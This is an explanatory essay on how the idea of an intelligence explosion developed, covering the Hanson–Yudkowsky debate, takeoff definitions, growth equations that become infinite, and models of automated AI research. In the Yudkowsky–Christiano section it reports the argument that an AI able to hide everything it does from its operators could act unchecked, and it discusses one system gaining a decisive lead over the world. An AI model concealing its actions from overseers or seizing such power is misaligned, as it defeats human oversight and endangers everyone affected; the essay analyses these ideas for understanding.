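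In Yudkowsky's model, an AI that does its own research escapes both limits because it improves its own thinking and needs less from outside. He argues that making chip researchers think twice as fast would help far more than giving them a computer that is twice as fast. Hanson answered that a model that includes only the researchers' speed leaves out variables found in even the simplest standard growth models. The economy already has many loops in which one kind of growth feeds another, and they do not make growth accelerate.

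Engelbart's failure is good evidence about people with better tools but weaker evidence about a system that could replace those people, so Yudkowsky's distinction is valid. But his percentages are only illustrations, and he had no measurement of what share of an AI's performance its improvements to itself would affect.

They also disagreed about what a mind is made of. Hanson compared minds to cities. Someone could design a new city with much better roads and pipes than New York, but few people would move there, because most of a city's value is in its contents. He thought an AI likewise needs a vast amount of knowledge, which many groups can gather gradually and no clever design can replace. Yudkowsky thought intelligence was more like a car, a machine with inputs and outputs that one team might build much better than anyone else. He pointed out that chimpanzee brains have mostly the same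 areas as ours and are about a quarter the size, yet four chimpanzees together cannot match one person. Hanson suspected that the important difference was the human ability to accumulate knowledge that would otherwise be lost when its owner died.

This mattered for the idea of a decisive lead, since knowledge spreads more easily than a secret design. Hanson argued that early winners had been taking a smaller share with each great transition:

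- A few thousand individuals at most were the ancestors of everyone alive now, after the bottlenecks that followed the appearance of human brains.
- Farming spread more evenly. In Europe, Africa and Bali, invading farmers seem to have contributed about 20–50% of the later population, and the rest descended from locals who had learned to farm in time.
- The Industrial Revolution began in Britain, but Britain did not gain much relative to the rest of Western Europe.

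He attributed this partly to better information sharing and partly to growing dependence between regions. He therefore expected only moderate inequality from the next transition, which he thought would come from emulations, working copies of human brains in software. The leading project might be a year ahead of its rivals and make trillions in extra profit, but it would have to sell its product to a world that needed months or years to adjust.

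Yudkowsky expected much less sharing between AIs. Two systems with different designs might store knowledge in ways the other could not use, so each would find it easier to relearn everything itself. Improvements to their code would also be hard to share, so he expected one coherent system to pull ahead.

These disputes stemmed from a disagreement about evidence. Hanson preferred an outside view, which predicts an event from earlier events of the same kind. Yudkowsky thought AI had no useful precedents and that people could only reason loosely about causes. From such reasoning he concluded that an AI would probably become powerful very quickly by human standards, but not exactly how quickly. Each could therefore discount much of the other's case. Yudkowsky later conceded that deep learning, the training of large neural networks, had scaled and generalised much faster and earlier than the view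 he had defended against Hanson implied.

One of their misunderstandings was about the word "friendliness". Hanson listed factors that would let one competitor dominate all the others, and treated them as reasons to worry about its friendliness. Yudkowsky objected that he himself used the word for a system's final values and behaviour, so a mind more powerful than every other could be Friendly if it did not kill people or order them about. Their debate was mainly about who would have power after a takeoff, which does not settle what the powerful would want.

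### The AAAI panel

AI researchers had meanwhile begun to respond. In 2008 Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research, then president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), set up a panel on the long-term future of the field and co-chaired it with Bart Selman of Cornell University. AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists 25 participants, among them Andrew Ng, Tom Mitchell and Barbara Grosz. They discussed the subject by email and phone for several months, then met in February 2009 at Asilomar in California, where molecular biologists had discussed the dangers of recombinant DNA in 1975.

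In *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, Horvitz and Selman (2009) reported "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion, a "coming singularity" and a large-scale loss of control. One of the panel's three subgroups dealt with these subjects, and the other two dealt with nearer-term problems such as privacy, criminal uses of AI and legal liability. The panel wanted scientists to reassure the public that radical outcomes were unlikely and to explain why.

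The report gives little of that explanation. It says that the field had shown "relatively graceful, ongoing progress", which AI scientists openly found somewhat disappointing. It contrasts this with the sudden advances in genetics that had led to the 1975 meeting. This record was a fair reason to see no immediate danger, but it is a weak argument against a later explosion, since Good's reasoning is compatible with slow progress beforehand.

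The panel still wanted more research on how to understand and verify the behaviour of complex systems, and some members wanted a better definition of "intelligence explosion" and the different forms it might take. Its report associates the "technological singularity" with Kurzweil and utopian ideas, and loss of control with popular novels and films. The Singularity Institute's position, that the same event could be wonderful or fatal depending on goals, fits neither description well.

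In *Intelligence Explosion*, a set of slides from about five years later, Selman recalled that the panel had seen no great urgency and that its members had found warnings from outside AI too alarmist. But by the time of the slides, a good fraction of AI researchers thought progress was accelerating dramatically. The main reason he gave was that machine perception had finally begun to work after more than fifty years. He added that the field had not predicted this, and that many researchers had moved away from the neural networks behind it.

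Selman did not credit any new argument for an intelligence explosion and still saw no consensus about what to do. But his suggestions included safeguards inside AI systems and "Friendly AI by design", which he attributed to Stuart Russell, an AI researcher at Berkeley. Some of the institute's vocabulary had reached the mainstream, though the word "singularity" does not appear in his slides.

### Why the Singularity Institute changed its name

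The institute had done a good deal to popularise the word "singularity". It held a Singularity Summit every year from 2006 to 2012, as Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* notes. In December 2012 it sold the Summit to Singularity University, which had opened in 2009 at a NASA research centre in California to prepare leaders for accelerating change. The university used the word to mean accelerating change, while the institute used it to mean the intelligence explosion.

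A month later the institute announced its new name, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI (2013) explained that it had agreed to the change as part of the sale, to avoid confusion between the two brands. In its market research, researchers said they could feel awkward working for an organisation whose name sounded too narrow or "partisan". They also warned that its activities might change, so a general name would be safer. MIRI added that the new name was easy to spell.

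The institute's work changed along with its name. It had already handed its rationality training to another organisation, and MIRI wrote that its new website reflected a recent shift from "movement-building" to technical research. A name that suited a movement was less useful to an organisation that wanted to recruit mathematicians. In *Singularity Institute is now Machine Intelligence* (2013), a discussion on the forum LessWrong, one commenter welcomed the change because the word "singularity" had "pretty much lost its meaning".

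MIRI kept the thesis. It said that its mission of making smarter-than-human intelligence benefit society had not changed, and in the same year it published the debate with Hanson as a book, which included a long technical report by Yudkowsky on the economics of an intelligence explosion. Descriptions of the debate also varied in wording while its subject stayed the same. In the Alignment Forum wiki entry *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, Dai and Crowley describe it as a debate about the "Technological Singularity", while the foreword to MIRI's book describes it as one about whether generally intelligent AIs will be able to improve their own capabilities very quickly.

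### Bostrom's choice of "takeoff"

Bostrom gave the intellectual reasons for dropping the word in *Superintelligence* (2014), the book that brought the argument about AI risk to a wide readership. He wrote that "singularity" had been used confusedly in many senses and had picked up utopian, almost millenarian associations. Most of these meanings and associations were irrelevant to his argument, so he preferred more precise terms. He kept the term "intelligence explosion" and the argument that the first superintelligence might gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate the world.

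Bostrom's main term for the event was "takeoff", which was already in use. In 2008, Yudkowsky had told Hanson that "Local vs. Global Takeoff" would be a better title for one of Hanson's posts. Bostrom measured takeoff from human-level intelligence to superintelligence. AI Impacts, a research group on the long-term effects of AI, gives his three takeoff speeds as follows.

| Takeoff | How long it takes |
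|---|---|
| Slow | Decades or centuries |
| Moderate | Months or years |
| Fast | Minutes to days |

The new term allowed for an intelligence explosion without assuming it would be fast. People could now accept that superintelligence would come and argue only about the speed, which had been much of the debate between Hanson and Yudkowsky. The term also left out Vinge's prediction horizon.

However, the term inherited the problem of an unclear starting point. Machines passed people at arithmetic long ago and may pass them at other tasks decades apart, so there may be no clear moment when AI reaches the human level from which to time a takeoff. AI Impacts notes that the criteria for saying a takeoff has happened are generally ambiguous.

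### Christiano's test

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, tried to remove this ambiguity in his essay *Takeoff Speeds* (2018) by defining a slow takeoff in terms of world output instead of intelligence. A takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. He expected the same pattern at slower growth rates, with an eight-year doubling before a two-year one.

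World output has recently grown by about 3% a year, which doubles it in roughly 23 years. Doubling in four years takes growth of about 19% a year, and doubling in one year takes 100%. If output starts at 100, a slow takeoff might bring it to 200 after four years and 400 after the fifth. In a fast takeoff, output might grow at 3% for four years, to about 113, and then reach 225 in the fifth. For a takeoff to count as slow, the four-year doubling must end before the one-year doubling begins. Without that condition, a fast takeoff would also count as slow, because in a growing economy, output at least doubles over any four-year period that includes a one-year doubling.

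Both takeoffs in this example are over in five years, so "slow" is an odd word for either. Readers objected that it suggested decades of gradual change with plenty of time to adapt. Christiano meant that the world would already be changing very rapidly before anyone built a superintelligence. He did not mean that there would be no singularity, a view he considered unusual among people who worked on AI risk. By the end of the fourth year in the example, the slow takeoff has produced almost twice as much output as the fast one. AI has more effect sooner in a slow takeoff, and people have some warning, though perhaps only a few years of it.

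He argues that before anyone has an incredibly intelligent AI, somebody will probably have a slightly worse one, which would already transform the economy and military power almost as much. Developers are trying to make AI useful, and usefulness tends to improve gradually when many people work on it.

Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) argued about this at length. Yudkowsky accepted that there would be precursors but denied that they would have anything close to the same effects. In his view, an AI that can hide 95% of what it is doing from its operators will do nothing, because they would catch it, whereas one that can hide everything can act. Similarly, chimpanzees have most of what goes into a human brain but have not got a tenth of the way to the Moon. Christiano had already replied in his essay that evolution did not select chimpanzees for usefulness, whereas developers try to make AI useful.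 Yudkowsky thought this explained why AI might be different but gave no reason to expect that it would be. He argued that natural selection had found some small change that opened a huge range of new abilities at once, so such changes must exist, and AI developers might find one too.

The chimpanzee example shows that a sudden jump in abilities is possible, but a single case can't show how likely a jump is when thousands of engineers are measuring progress at every step. Christiano's argument seems better for abilities that companies can sell as they improve, and Yudkowsky's for abilities, like complete concealment, that are of little use until they are nearly perfect.

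Yudkowsky also objected to using world output as the measure, because regulation and slow adoption might keep it close to its usual path while AI became much more capable in laboratories. He mainly expected 5% growth until everyone suddenly died, with no period of 3,000% annual growth. On that view, the result of Christiano's test would still be "fast", but only after everyone had died. By 2026 world output had not doubled within four years, let alone one, so the test was still unresolved.

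The test kept the idea of growth far faster than any in history and turned a vague dispute into a disagreement about numbers. It did not specify a mechanism, since any cause of a four-year doubling would count, and it dropped the idea of a decisive lead. Christiano rejected the picture in which whoever builds AGI gains a decisive strategic advantage and growth jumps from 3% a year to 3,000% without a period of 30% growth in between.

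### Transformative AI

Another replacement dropped even more of the old idea. In 2016 Holden Karnofsky was explaining why Open Philanthropy, a large charitable funder now called Coefficient Giving, would make the risks of advanced AI a priority. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, defined transformative AI as AI that brings about a transition comparable to, or more significant than, the agricultural or industrial revolution. This left a lot of room for judgement, so he added a more detailed definition, under which any one of the following is enough:

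- AI that could do everything human scientists do, without their help, in developing a technology that goes on to drive such a transition.
- AI that could do, unaided and at about the cost of human workers, the tasks behind most of the world's full-time jobs in 2016 or more than half of its wages.
- Surveillance, autonomous weapons or some other AI technology that itself becomes the main driver of such a transition.

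Neither definition strictly implies the other, though he thought that anything meeting the second would quite likely meet the first. Both depend on a system's effects, so one that read the scientific literature and designed experiments extremely well might qualify even if it could not do most human jobs. A system that made mass surveillance cheap might also qualify. AGI and superintelligence are usually harder to reach, because they require ability across nearly all domains.

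The definition kept the historical scale of the singularity but dropped almost everything else, including self-improvement, speed and greater-than-human minds. The reason to act early was now that something enormous might come soon, whether or not it came suddenly. Karnofsky put the chance of transformative AI within 20 years at 10% or more, and wrote that without this view he would not have given the subject such high priority. He based his estimate largely on detailed conversations with three technical advisers, including Dario Amodei, who later headed the AI company Anthropic, and said he could not set out all of his reasons. He thought surveys of experts had not helped much because most respondents seemed to answer off the cuff.

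The term also turned out to be ambiguous. *Defining and Unpacking Transformative AI* points out that some people use it for changes on the scale of electricity or the internal combustion engine, and others for changes on the scale of the agricultural or industrial revolution. Open Philanthropy had to publish a note to stress how large a change it meant. Ajeya Cotra, one of its researchers, later used the term for software that would make the world economy grow ten times faster if people used it wherever it was profitable. Her definition is much more exact and much closer to Christiano's test, but a system might meet Karnofsky's third condition and still fall far short of hers.

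### Davidson's model of takeoff

Tom Davidson's *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, which Open Philanthropy published in 2023, brought back the feedback loop. He asked how long it would take to get from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to AI that could readily automate all of them. "Readily" means companies would find it profitable to make the necessary changes and could make them within a year.

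This starting point is much earlier than Bostrom's. Davidson thought most of the disagreement about speed concerned the period before AI reached human level. He chose 20% because a few isolated successes, such as self-driving cars, might be enough to reach 5%, and by 50% the transformation might already be under way. He acknowledged that the choice was fairly arbitrary.

He measured the distance in "effective compute", which combines the amount of computation used in training with the quality of the software. For the largest training run at any time,

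effective compute = software quality × computation per dollar × dollars spent.

Software quality doubles when better algorithms let developers train the same system with half the computation. Davidson's best guess was that AI able to perform all cognitive tasks would need 10,000 times as much effective compute as AI able to perform 20% of them, though he considered anything from 10 to 100 million times plausible.

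He then estimated how long developers would take to cover that distance. With human investment alone, effective compute would grow about threefold a year on average, and a 10,000-fold increase would take about eight years. A more careful treatment of investment and bottlenecks lengthened the estimate to about twelve years. But AI would also be automating a growing share of software and chip research, and including this effect cut the estimate to about five years. When he varied all the assumptions over their plausible ranges, the median was about three years, with a 10% chance of less than ten months and a 10% chance of more than twelve years.

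Davidson's own estimate had the same median but a wider range, from about four months to twenty years. He adjusted the results by eye, partly because the model has AI improve smoothly with research effort, which rules out some kinds of sudden jump, and partly because it ignores delays in training and deployment. The model also assumes that developers will reach AGI by improving and scaling up existing methods. If AGI needs a fundamentally new approach, the distance in effective compute may mean very little.

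The report treated the step from AGI to superintelligence, which was all Bostrom meant by takeoff, as a side issue. Davidson expected this step to take less than a year, because software was already doubling in efficiency about once a year and AGI would increase the research effort on it more than tenfold. This is close to the old intelligence explosion, except that it follows several years in which partly automated research has been speeding up.

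*Davidson On Takeoff Speeds*, another post on Astral Codex Ten, says "slow takeoff" was the wrong name for this kind of forecast, since progress could be gradual and continuous but also fast and frightening. Davidson instead gave the takeoff's length in years. He kept the loop in which AI speeds up AI research, but dropped the idea that it begins on the day a machine first surpasses its designers. His model has no single project that pulls ahead of all the others, so it cannot show whether the first system would gain a decisive lead.

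## Growth equations that become infinite at a finite date

In Davidson's model, better AI speeds up the research that produces better AI, and a single equation can describe this loop. If the feedback is strong enough, the equation's solution reaches infinity at a finite date. That date is a singularity in the literal, mathematical sense. Kurzweil's curves stay finite at every date, so they have no such singularity.

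### The equation and its exponent

Let A be some measure of AI capability, and suppose that its rate of growth depends only on its present level:

dA/dt = kA^p.

The constant k sets the pace, and the growth exponent p sets how strongly existing capability helps to create more. With p = 1, A grows exponentially, as A₀e^(kt). With p below 1, growth is slower than exponential. For example, p = 0 gives a straight line, and p = 1/2 gives growth with the square of time. For any p other than 1 the solution is

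A(t) = [A₀^(1−p) − (p − 1)kt]^(−1/(p−1)).

When p is above 1, the expression in square brackets shrinks to zero, and A becomes infinite at

t* = 1 / [(p − 1)kA₀^(p−1)].

Mathematicians call this hyperbolic growth. Take A₀ = 1, k = 1 per year and p = 1.5. The first doubling takes about seven months, and each later doubling takes about 29% less time than the one before. Infinitely many doublings therefore fit into two years, just as 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + ... never exceeds 1. A reaches a thousand times its starting value after about 1.94 years, roughly three weeks before it becomes infinite.

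| Exponent p | Time to a thousandfold rise | Time to infinity |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 61 years | Never |
| 1 | 6.9 years | Never |
| 1.01 | 6.7 years | 100 years |
| 1.1 | 5.0 years | 10 years |
| 1.5 | 1.94 years | 2 years |
| 2 | 0.999 years | 1 year |

When p is close to 1, a small change in it greatly shifts the date of the singularity but barely affects predictions for the next few years. Measuring p to within only 1% would not be enough to distinguish p = 1 from p = 1.01, and so would not be enough to determine whether there is a singularity.

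### Von Foerster's doomsday

The best-known date of this kind, 13 November 2026, comes from a 1960 paper in *Science* by Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot of the University of Illinois. They argued that crowding makes most animals compete, which slows their population growth, but that people can communicate, so a larger human population might cope better with nature and grow faster. They fitted this idea to 24 estimates of world population between the time of Christ and 1958. The best fit had p close to 2 and put the population at roughly 179 billion divided by the number of years left until that date.

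The exact day, a Friday the 13th, was partly a joke, since the fit left a margin of five and a half years either way. TIME's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D* (1960) reported that von Foerster did not expect an infinite population. But the curve described the past well. The three researchers calculated that Charlemagne could have used it to predict the date to within 300 years, and Napoleon to within 30. They pointed out that they had to extend the time span of the data by only 4%, but over that 4% the population on the curve rises from under three billion to infinity.

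World population growth peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and had halved by 2020, according to *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman, 2020). On the curve that becomes infinite in November 2026, growth should have risen from about 1.7% in 1968 to 3% in 1994 and 14% at the start of 2020. Even so, the total population did not fall below the curve until around 2000. A 1987 item from *Science*, listed on the website of the cybernetics scholar Umpleby, was called "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule", and *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* (Willms) notes that the population was still ahead in 1994. For the start of 2020, the curve gives about 27 billion people, more than three times the real number. In October 2026, a month before the predicted date, *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) noted that the population was still finite.

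*End of the world in 2026?*, a post on a physics blog, attributes the model's failure to its lack of any limit on resources. Limited resources would eventually have slowed population growth, but falling birth rates better explain why it slowed when it did. For most of history, better farming allowed more people to live. In the last century, people in most of the world became richer and had fewer children, so greater prosperity no longer sped up population growth. The post also shows that a doomsday around 2100, with a slightly different exponent, fits reasonably well, so the original margin of error understated the uncertainty in the date.

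Alexander (2019) argues in *1960* that the old loop broke because economic growth stopped producing more people, and so more researchers. He adds that AI might restore the loop by letting people turn money directly into research labour.

### Machine speeds and world output

Ray Solomonoff, a pioneer of the mathematical theory of machine learning, described such a loop in 1985. Genewein and colleagues credit him with the first discussion of hyperbolic growth in AI self-improvement. Ord gives a simple version of Solomonoff's model. Suppose AI takes over the research that makes computers faster, and the first doubling of speed takes two years. The AI researchers then run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. The speed becomes infinite after four years. Halving the doubling time at each step corresponds to p = 2, close to von Foerster's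 exponent.

Hans Moravec, a roboticist, later found that speeds need not rise exponentially from one generation of machines to the next to produce a singularity. If they rise as 1, 4, 9, 16..., the durations add up to only about 1.6 times the first. If they rise as 1, 2, 3, 4..., the total has no limit and there is no singularity. Both versions leave out the growing difficulty of chip research. Solomonoff's model also can't be checked against a calendar date, because the countdown starts only when machines can do the research.

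David Roodman, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, applied the equation to world output from 10,000 BCE, when he estimates it was $1.6 billion (four million people living on $400 a year each, in 1990 dollars), to 2019, when it was $73.6 trillion. A hyperbolic curve fits the data very well. He then added random shocks to represent events such as plagues and chance inventions, and ran thousands of simulations. In simulations starting from 10,000 BCE, the median year in which output becomes infinite is 1527. In those starting from 2019, it is 2047, with a 95% confidence range of 16 years either way. That range does not account for the possibility that the equation is wrong.

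There is good reason for such doubt. When Roodman fitted the model only to the data before each date, actual output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was above the 90th percentile of the forecast, while all four figures since 1990 were low. Random noise would not cluster this way. The recent shortfall also resembles the decades when population growth was slowing but total population had not yet left von Foerster's curve.

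*Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson, 2021) uses the link between output and population to explain both the earlier acceleration in growth and the recent steady growth. Over thousands of years, more output supported more people, who had more ideas, which raised output further. This link weakened when birth rates fell, and output per person in the leading economies has grown at a steady rate for about 150 years. *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth*, a forum post, adds that the models its writer finds most plausible need an exponentially growing population just to sustain exponential growth. Steady growth since 1880 is therefore unsurprising under those models, which still allow growth to accelerate if output starts to create new workers again.

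Roodman does not expect infinite output. In the technical paper behind his essay (Roodman 2020), he finds that the infinities disappear once the model includes natural resources that the economy can use up, and that an explosion can then lead to a collapse. He interprets the result as a sign that the world economy is unstable over the long run, a much weaker claim than a forecast for 2047.

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2015), the economist William Nordhaus looks for signs of an approaching singularity in economic statistics. He defines a singularity as a boundary beyond which economic growth accelerates sharply, whether or not any equation reaches infinity. In his model, the crucial factor is how easily information can replace conventional inputs such as labour. If it replaces them easily, cheap computing can take over a growing share of the economy and raise growth.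 If it does not, the scarce conventional inputs limit output however cheap computing becomes.

The forum post *Are we approaching the singularity?* summarises Nordhaus's six tests for whether a singularity is near. If one were, productivity growth should be speeding up, but it was slowing. The share of income going to the owners of capital should also be approaching 100%. Nordhaus concluded that a singularity was not near, meaning not before 2100. His tests are good evidence about the whole economy in the years they cover, but they would probably miss the early part of a feedback loop inside a few AI companies, because software can improve for some time before national productivity changes.

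### From a model of research to the exponent

Recent models of AI research don't fit p to history. They derive it from an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995:

dA/dt = δL^λ A^(1−β).

Jones used A for the level of technology, L for the number of researchers and δ for a constant. The exponent λ measures how much extra researchers help. He took it to be at most 1 because people working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas become harder to find. With a fixed number of researchers and β above zero, the equation has p = 1 − β, so technology grows more slowly than exponentially. The economy in Jones's model keeps growing exponentially only because its population does.

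To apply the equation to AI, let A be the efficiency of AI software and C the amount of computing power available for research. Suppose AI does all the research. Software that is twice as efficient lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, so research labour is L = CA. Substituting this gives

dA/dt = δC^λ A^(1+λ−β).

If computing power stays constant, this is the equation at the start of the section, with k = δC^λ and

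p = 1 + λ − β.

So p is above 1 exactly when λ is greater than β or, equivalently, since β is positive, when r = λ/β is greater than 1. The ratio r is the returns to research effort, a measure of whether added research labour outpaces the growing difficulty of finding ideas. (Ord uses r for the exponent called p here.) Because p − 1 = β(r − 1), p and r cross 1 together, but they are equal only if β is 1 or if p and r are both 1.

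Suppose λ = 0.6 and β = 0.4, so that r = 1.5 and p = 1.2. Doubling software efficiency doubles the research labour, which makes research 2^0.6, or about 1.52, times as productive, but the next doubling is 2^0.4, or about 1.32, times as hard. The next doubling therefore takes about 13% less time. If β were 0.8, each doubling would take about 15% longer than the last, even with AI doing all the work.

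Because the chips stay the same, this models a software intelligence explosion, driven only by better algorithms, data and code. But A measures only how efficiently the software does its work. Ord points out that the result is an explosion of labour, with ever more researchers of the same ability. He thinks it may be a lower bound, since AI researchers could also try to make their successors more intelligent. Whether r is above 1 is a separate empirical dispute.

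### The length of one round

Economists use A^p largely for convenience, and this choice hides a possibility. Ord considers

dA/dt = A log A,

which grows faster than any exponential but is finite at every date. It might apply if each AI researcher became slightly more productive as the total number of researchers grew. Kurzweil preferred this equation in 2003 because he found it hard to see how a finite world could yield infinite knowledge. Start it at log A = 1, so that it begins at the same 100% annual rate as the example with p = 1.5. It produces a thousandfold rise after about 2.07 years, compared with 1.94 for the hyperbola. Rough data could hardly separate the two curves, yet one of them becomes infinite three weeks later and the other never does.

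A quantity A that grows at rate f(A) becomes infinite at a finite date if and only if the integral of dA/f(A), from its starting level to infinity, is finite. This integral is the total time A takes to grow from that level to infinity. Measurements over a limited range of A cannot settle whether the integral is finite, because faster growth at higher levels can offset slow growth at lower ones.

A differential equation also treats feedback as instantaneous. Real AI systems improve in rounds, because developers have to design, train and deploy one system before it can help with the next. If each round takes at least a week, say, and adds a finite amount, then only a finite number of rounds can happen before any given date, and the total gain by that date is finite. An equation that reaches infinity with continuous feedback gives only very fast growth when each round takes a fixed time.

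Ord proves that a singularity in this setting requires the durations of all the rounds to add up to a finite total and the gains to add up to infinity. The time per round must therefore approach zero quickly enough, and large gains cannot make up for slow rounds. If the nth round takes 1/n of a year, there is no singularity even if every round multiplies A by 2^A. If it takes 1/n^1.01 of a year, there is one even if the nth round adds only 1/n to A.

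The time for one round can differ from the doubling time. If each round takes six months but multiplies capability by ever larger factors, the doubling time falls towards zero, yet A never becomes infinite. Shrinking doubling times, like those in the forecasts behind the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, therefore indicate faster-than-exponential growth but not a mathematical singularity. The same is true of monthly growth rates that rise from 10% to 20% to 30%.

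Li and colleagues reach a similar result with a continuous model in which better software adds to research labour only after a delay. Any fixed delay, however short, prevents the singularity. With a three-month delay and their illustrative values, the logarithm of A doubles about every 6.4 months, which is still very fast. Their proof doesn't cover systems that also have some instantaneous feedback.

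The choice of scale, which caused trouble for Chalmers's argument, matters less here, because if A goes to infinity at some date, so does its logarithm. But some measures can become infinite without anything remarkable happening. The average time between a machine's mistakes, for example, becomes infinite when the machine stops making mistakes. Ord gives the same warning about the time horizons that the evaluation organisation METR uses to measure AI progress. A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that an AI system completes at a stated success rate. An infinite time horizon would mean perfect reliability on one range of computer tasks, and a system could have that and still learn slowly or lack originality.

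### How uncertain the date is

Research does not advance smoothly, so the date of a singularity would be uncertain even if the equation were right and its exponent known. In the main model of Li and colleagues, improvements arrive one at a time at random moments, and more often as capability rises. Each improvement multiplies capability by the same factor. A singularity is still certain in this model if r is above 1 and impossible otherwise, but it could occur on a range of dates.

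For illustration, they take λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01 from a working paper by Alan Chan and colleagues. (A λ above 1 means doubling research effort more than doubles progress, which Jones's version rules out.) They set the starting pace at one doubling every 4.5 months. The smooth equation then becomes infinite after 16.65 months. The table gives results for random improvements of different sizes, with times in months.

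| Gain from each improvement | Average date | 5th to 95th percentile | Improvements needed to detect acceleration | Average time of detection | Average time left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 16.7 | 15.5–17.9 | 130 | 6.6 | 10.1 |
| 10% | 17.0 | 13.4–21.0 | 30 | 11.4 | 5.6 |
| Twofold | 19.0 | 9.7–31.9 | 9 | 17.3 | 1.7 |
| Tenfold | 25.2 | 6.9–57.0 | 5 | 24.9 | 0.3 |

Chance largely averages out over many small improvements, but with a few large ones, the date could be less than seven months away or more than four and a half years away.

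The last three columns describe an observer who has to decide whether improvements are arriving at a steady or a rising rate, with at most a 5% chance of either mistake. If progress comes in 1% steps, the observer can recognise the acceleration with most of the time still left. If it comes in doublings, fewer than two months remain on average. These figures are optimistic because the observer sees every improvement when it happens and knows in advance both the starting rate and how much each improvement would raise it. Outsiders, who see product releases and published papers, would probably notice later and would also have to decide what counts as one improvement.

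With improvements that double capability, the expected time left is always about 4.2 times the current expected doubling time. The percentage uncertainty also stays the same until the end, so waiting narrows the forecast's margin of error in months only because less time is left.

Uncertainty about the exponent p makes the date of the singularity much harder to predict, because the time until it is proportional to 1/(p − 1). An exponent barely above 1 can put the singularity centuries away. If p could be arbitrarily close to 1, the average wait is infinite, even if p is certain to be above 1. The median can still be short. With one wide range of values for r, Li and colleagues find a median of 17.3 months in the cases where r is above 1, but a 7% chance of more than ten years. They stress that their numbers are not forecasts of AI development, but the method shows that a single date for a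 singularity can be nearly meaningless when the exponent is close to 1.

### Why the equation should fail before its date

The people who build these models do not expect infinite progress. Ord is not sure that anyone in the field believes it will happen, and Chan and colleagues treat the infinite value as the point where their model breaks down.

Capability might reach a ceiling set by physics, the type of chip or algorithm, or a shortage of data on some subjects. Ord thinks a minimum time for each round of improvement is a particularly likely limit. A new chipmaking method can take decades to develop, and a better way of training models takes months. Developers can change the software around a model in seconds, but those changes alone would probably stop helping before long. AI might greatly shorten all of these times without bringing them close to zero.

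He sketches how an explosion might then unfold. Progress starts at the exponential rate that human researchers can sustain. As AI takes over more of the work, rounds become shorter and growth is faster than exponential for a while. Once the rounds can't get any shorter, growth settles into a new and much faster exponential, then finally levels off near some ceiling. The hyperbola would describe only the second stage, but that stage could include a very large change. In the example with p = 1.5, an equation that stopped holding three weeks before the date at which it becomes infinite would already have described a thousandfold rise.

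## Whether automated AI research could accelerate itself

Growth can become faster than exponential in this way only if AI research feeds back on itself strongly enough, and that depends on how research works inside a few companies. Researchers have been trying to measure the strength of this feedback since about 2025.

Researchers mostly study the software intelligence explosion, in which AI software improves while the chips stay the same. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson examined it in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a report for the research organisation Forethought. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026), Chan, Winter and colleagues describe the mechanism and assess the evidence for it. Its 20 or so authors include Eth, Davidson, researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic, and Eric Horvitz, who co-chaired the sceptical AAAI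 panel of 2009.

Good imagined a single ultraintelligent machine. The newer version of the argument requires only a company that runs a very large number of AI systems as researchers. The systems don't have to be more intelligent than the company's best scientists, because their numbers and speed might be enough. The process can also begin while people still do much of the research.

Claims about AI speeding up AI research are easier to test than claims about intelligence in general, which nobody has a good scale for. A company can estimate what share of its research AI does, how much computation that takes and how quickly its models improve. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that even full automation need not cause an intelligence explosion, because ideas may become harder to find or some scarce input may hold the research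 back.

### How the loop works

The loop has four steps:

1. A developer trains an AI system that can do part of an AI researcher's job, such as writing code or running experiments.
2. The developer runs many copies of the system on its existing chips, which enlarges its research workforce.
3. The larger workforce finds improvements faster. Some make the AI cheaper to run, so the same chips support more copies. Others make it more capable, so each copy does better work or takes on new tasks.
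4. The developer puts the improved system to work on research, and the cycle repeats.

A developer can use new software in further AI research almost immediately, whereas better chips require years of manufacturing and construction. This kind of feedback is not new, since engineers already use better chips to run better chip-design software. Chan and colleagues think the difference is the share of the work that AI would do. Yudkowsky gave Hanson much the same answer about Engelbart's tools.

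Chan and colleagues estimate the size of an automated workforce by dividing the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) that a developer's chips can generate in a day by the number an AI system produces in a researcher's working day. OpenAI can generate roughly 10 trillion tokens a day, and models produced about 500,000 in attempts of up to eight hours at AI research tasks. That gives about 20 million researchers, or between 2 million and 200 million if the 500,000 figure is wrong by a factor of ten. The leading companies employ thousands of researchers. The estimate assumes that an AI system as good as a top human researcher would need no more computing power to run than today's systems. It also assumes that OpenAI leaves no capacity for customers.

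Twenty million automated researchers would not make progress thousands of times faster, because many would duplicate one another's work or wait for chips to run their experiments, and discoveries would get harder to make.

### Diminishing returns

Researchers estimate the returns to research effort, r, by comparing how fast a field's software has improved with how fast the effort put into it has grown. If efficiency doubles each time the total research effort so far doubles, r is 1, the threshold for acceleration.

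Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill (2025) found central estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9 in three subfields of AI. Chan and colleagues use these results. Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) compares two of Ho and Whitfill's estimates with one each from Eth and Davidson, Davidson and Thomas Houlden (2025), and Ege Erdil and colleagues (2024).

| Estimate | Subject | Central value of r | Range |
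|---|---|---|---|
| Eth and Davidson | Several areas of software | Not given | 1–4 |
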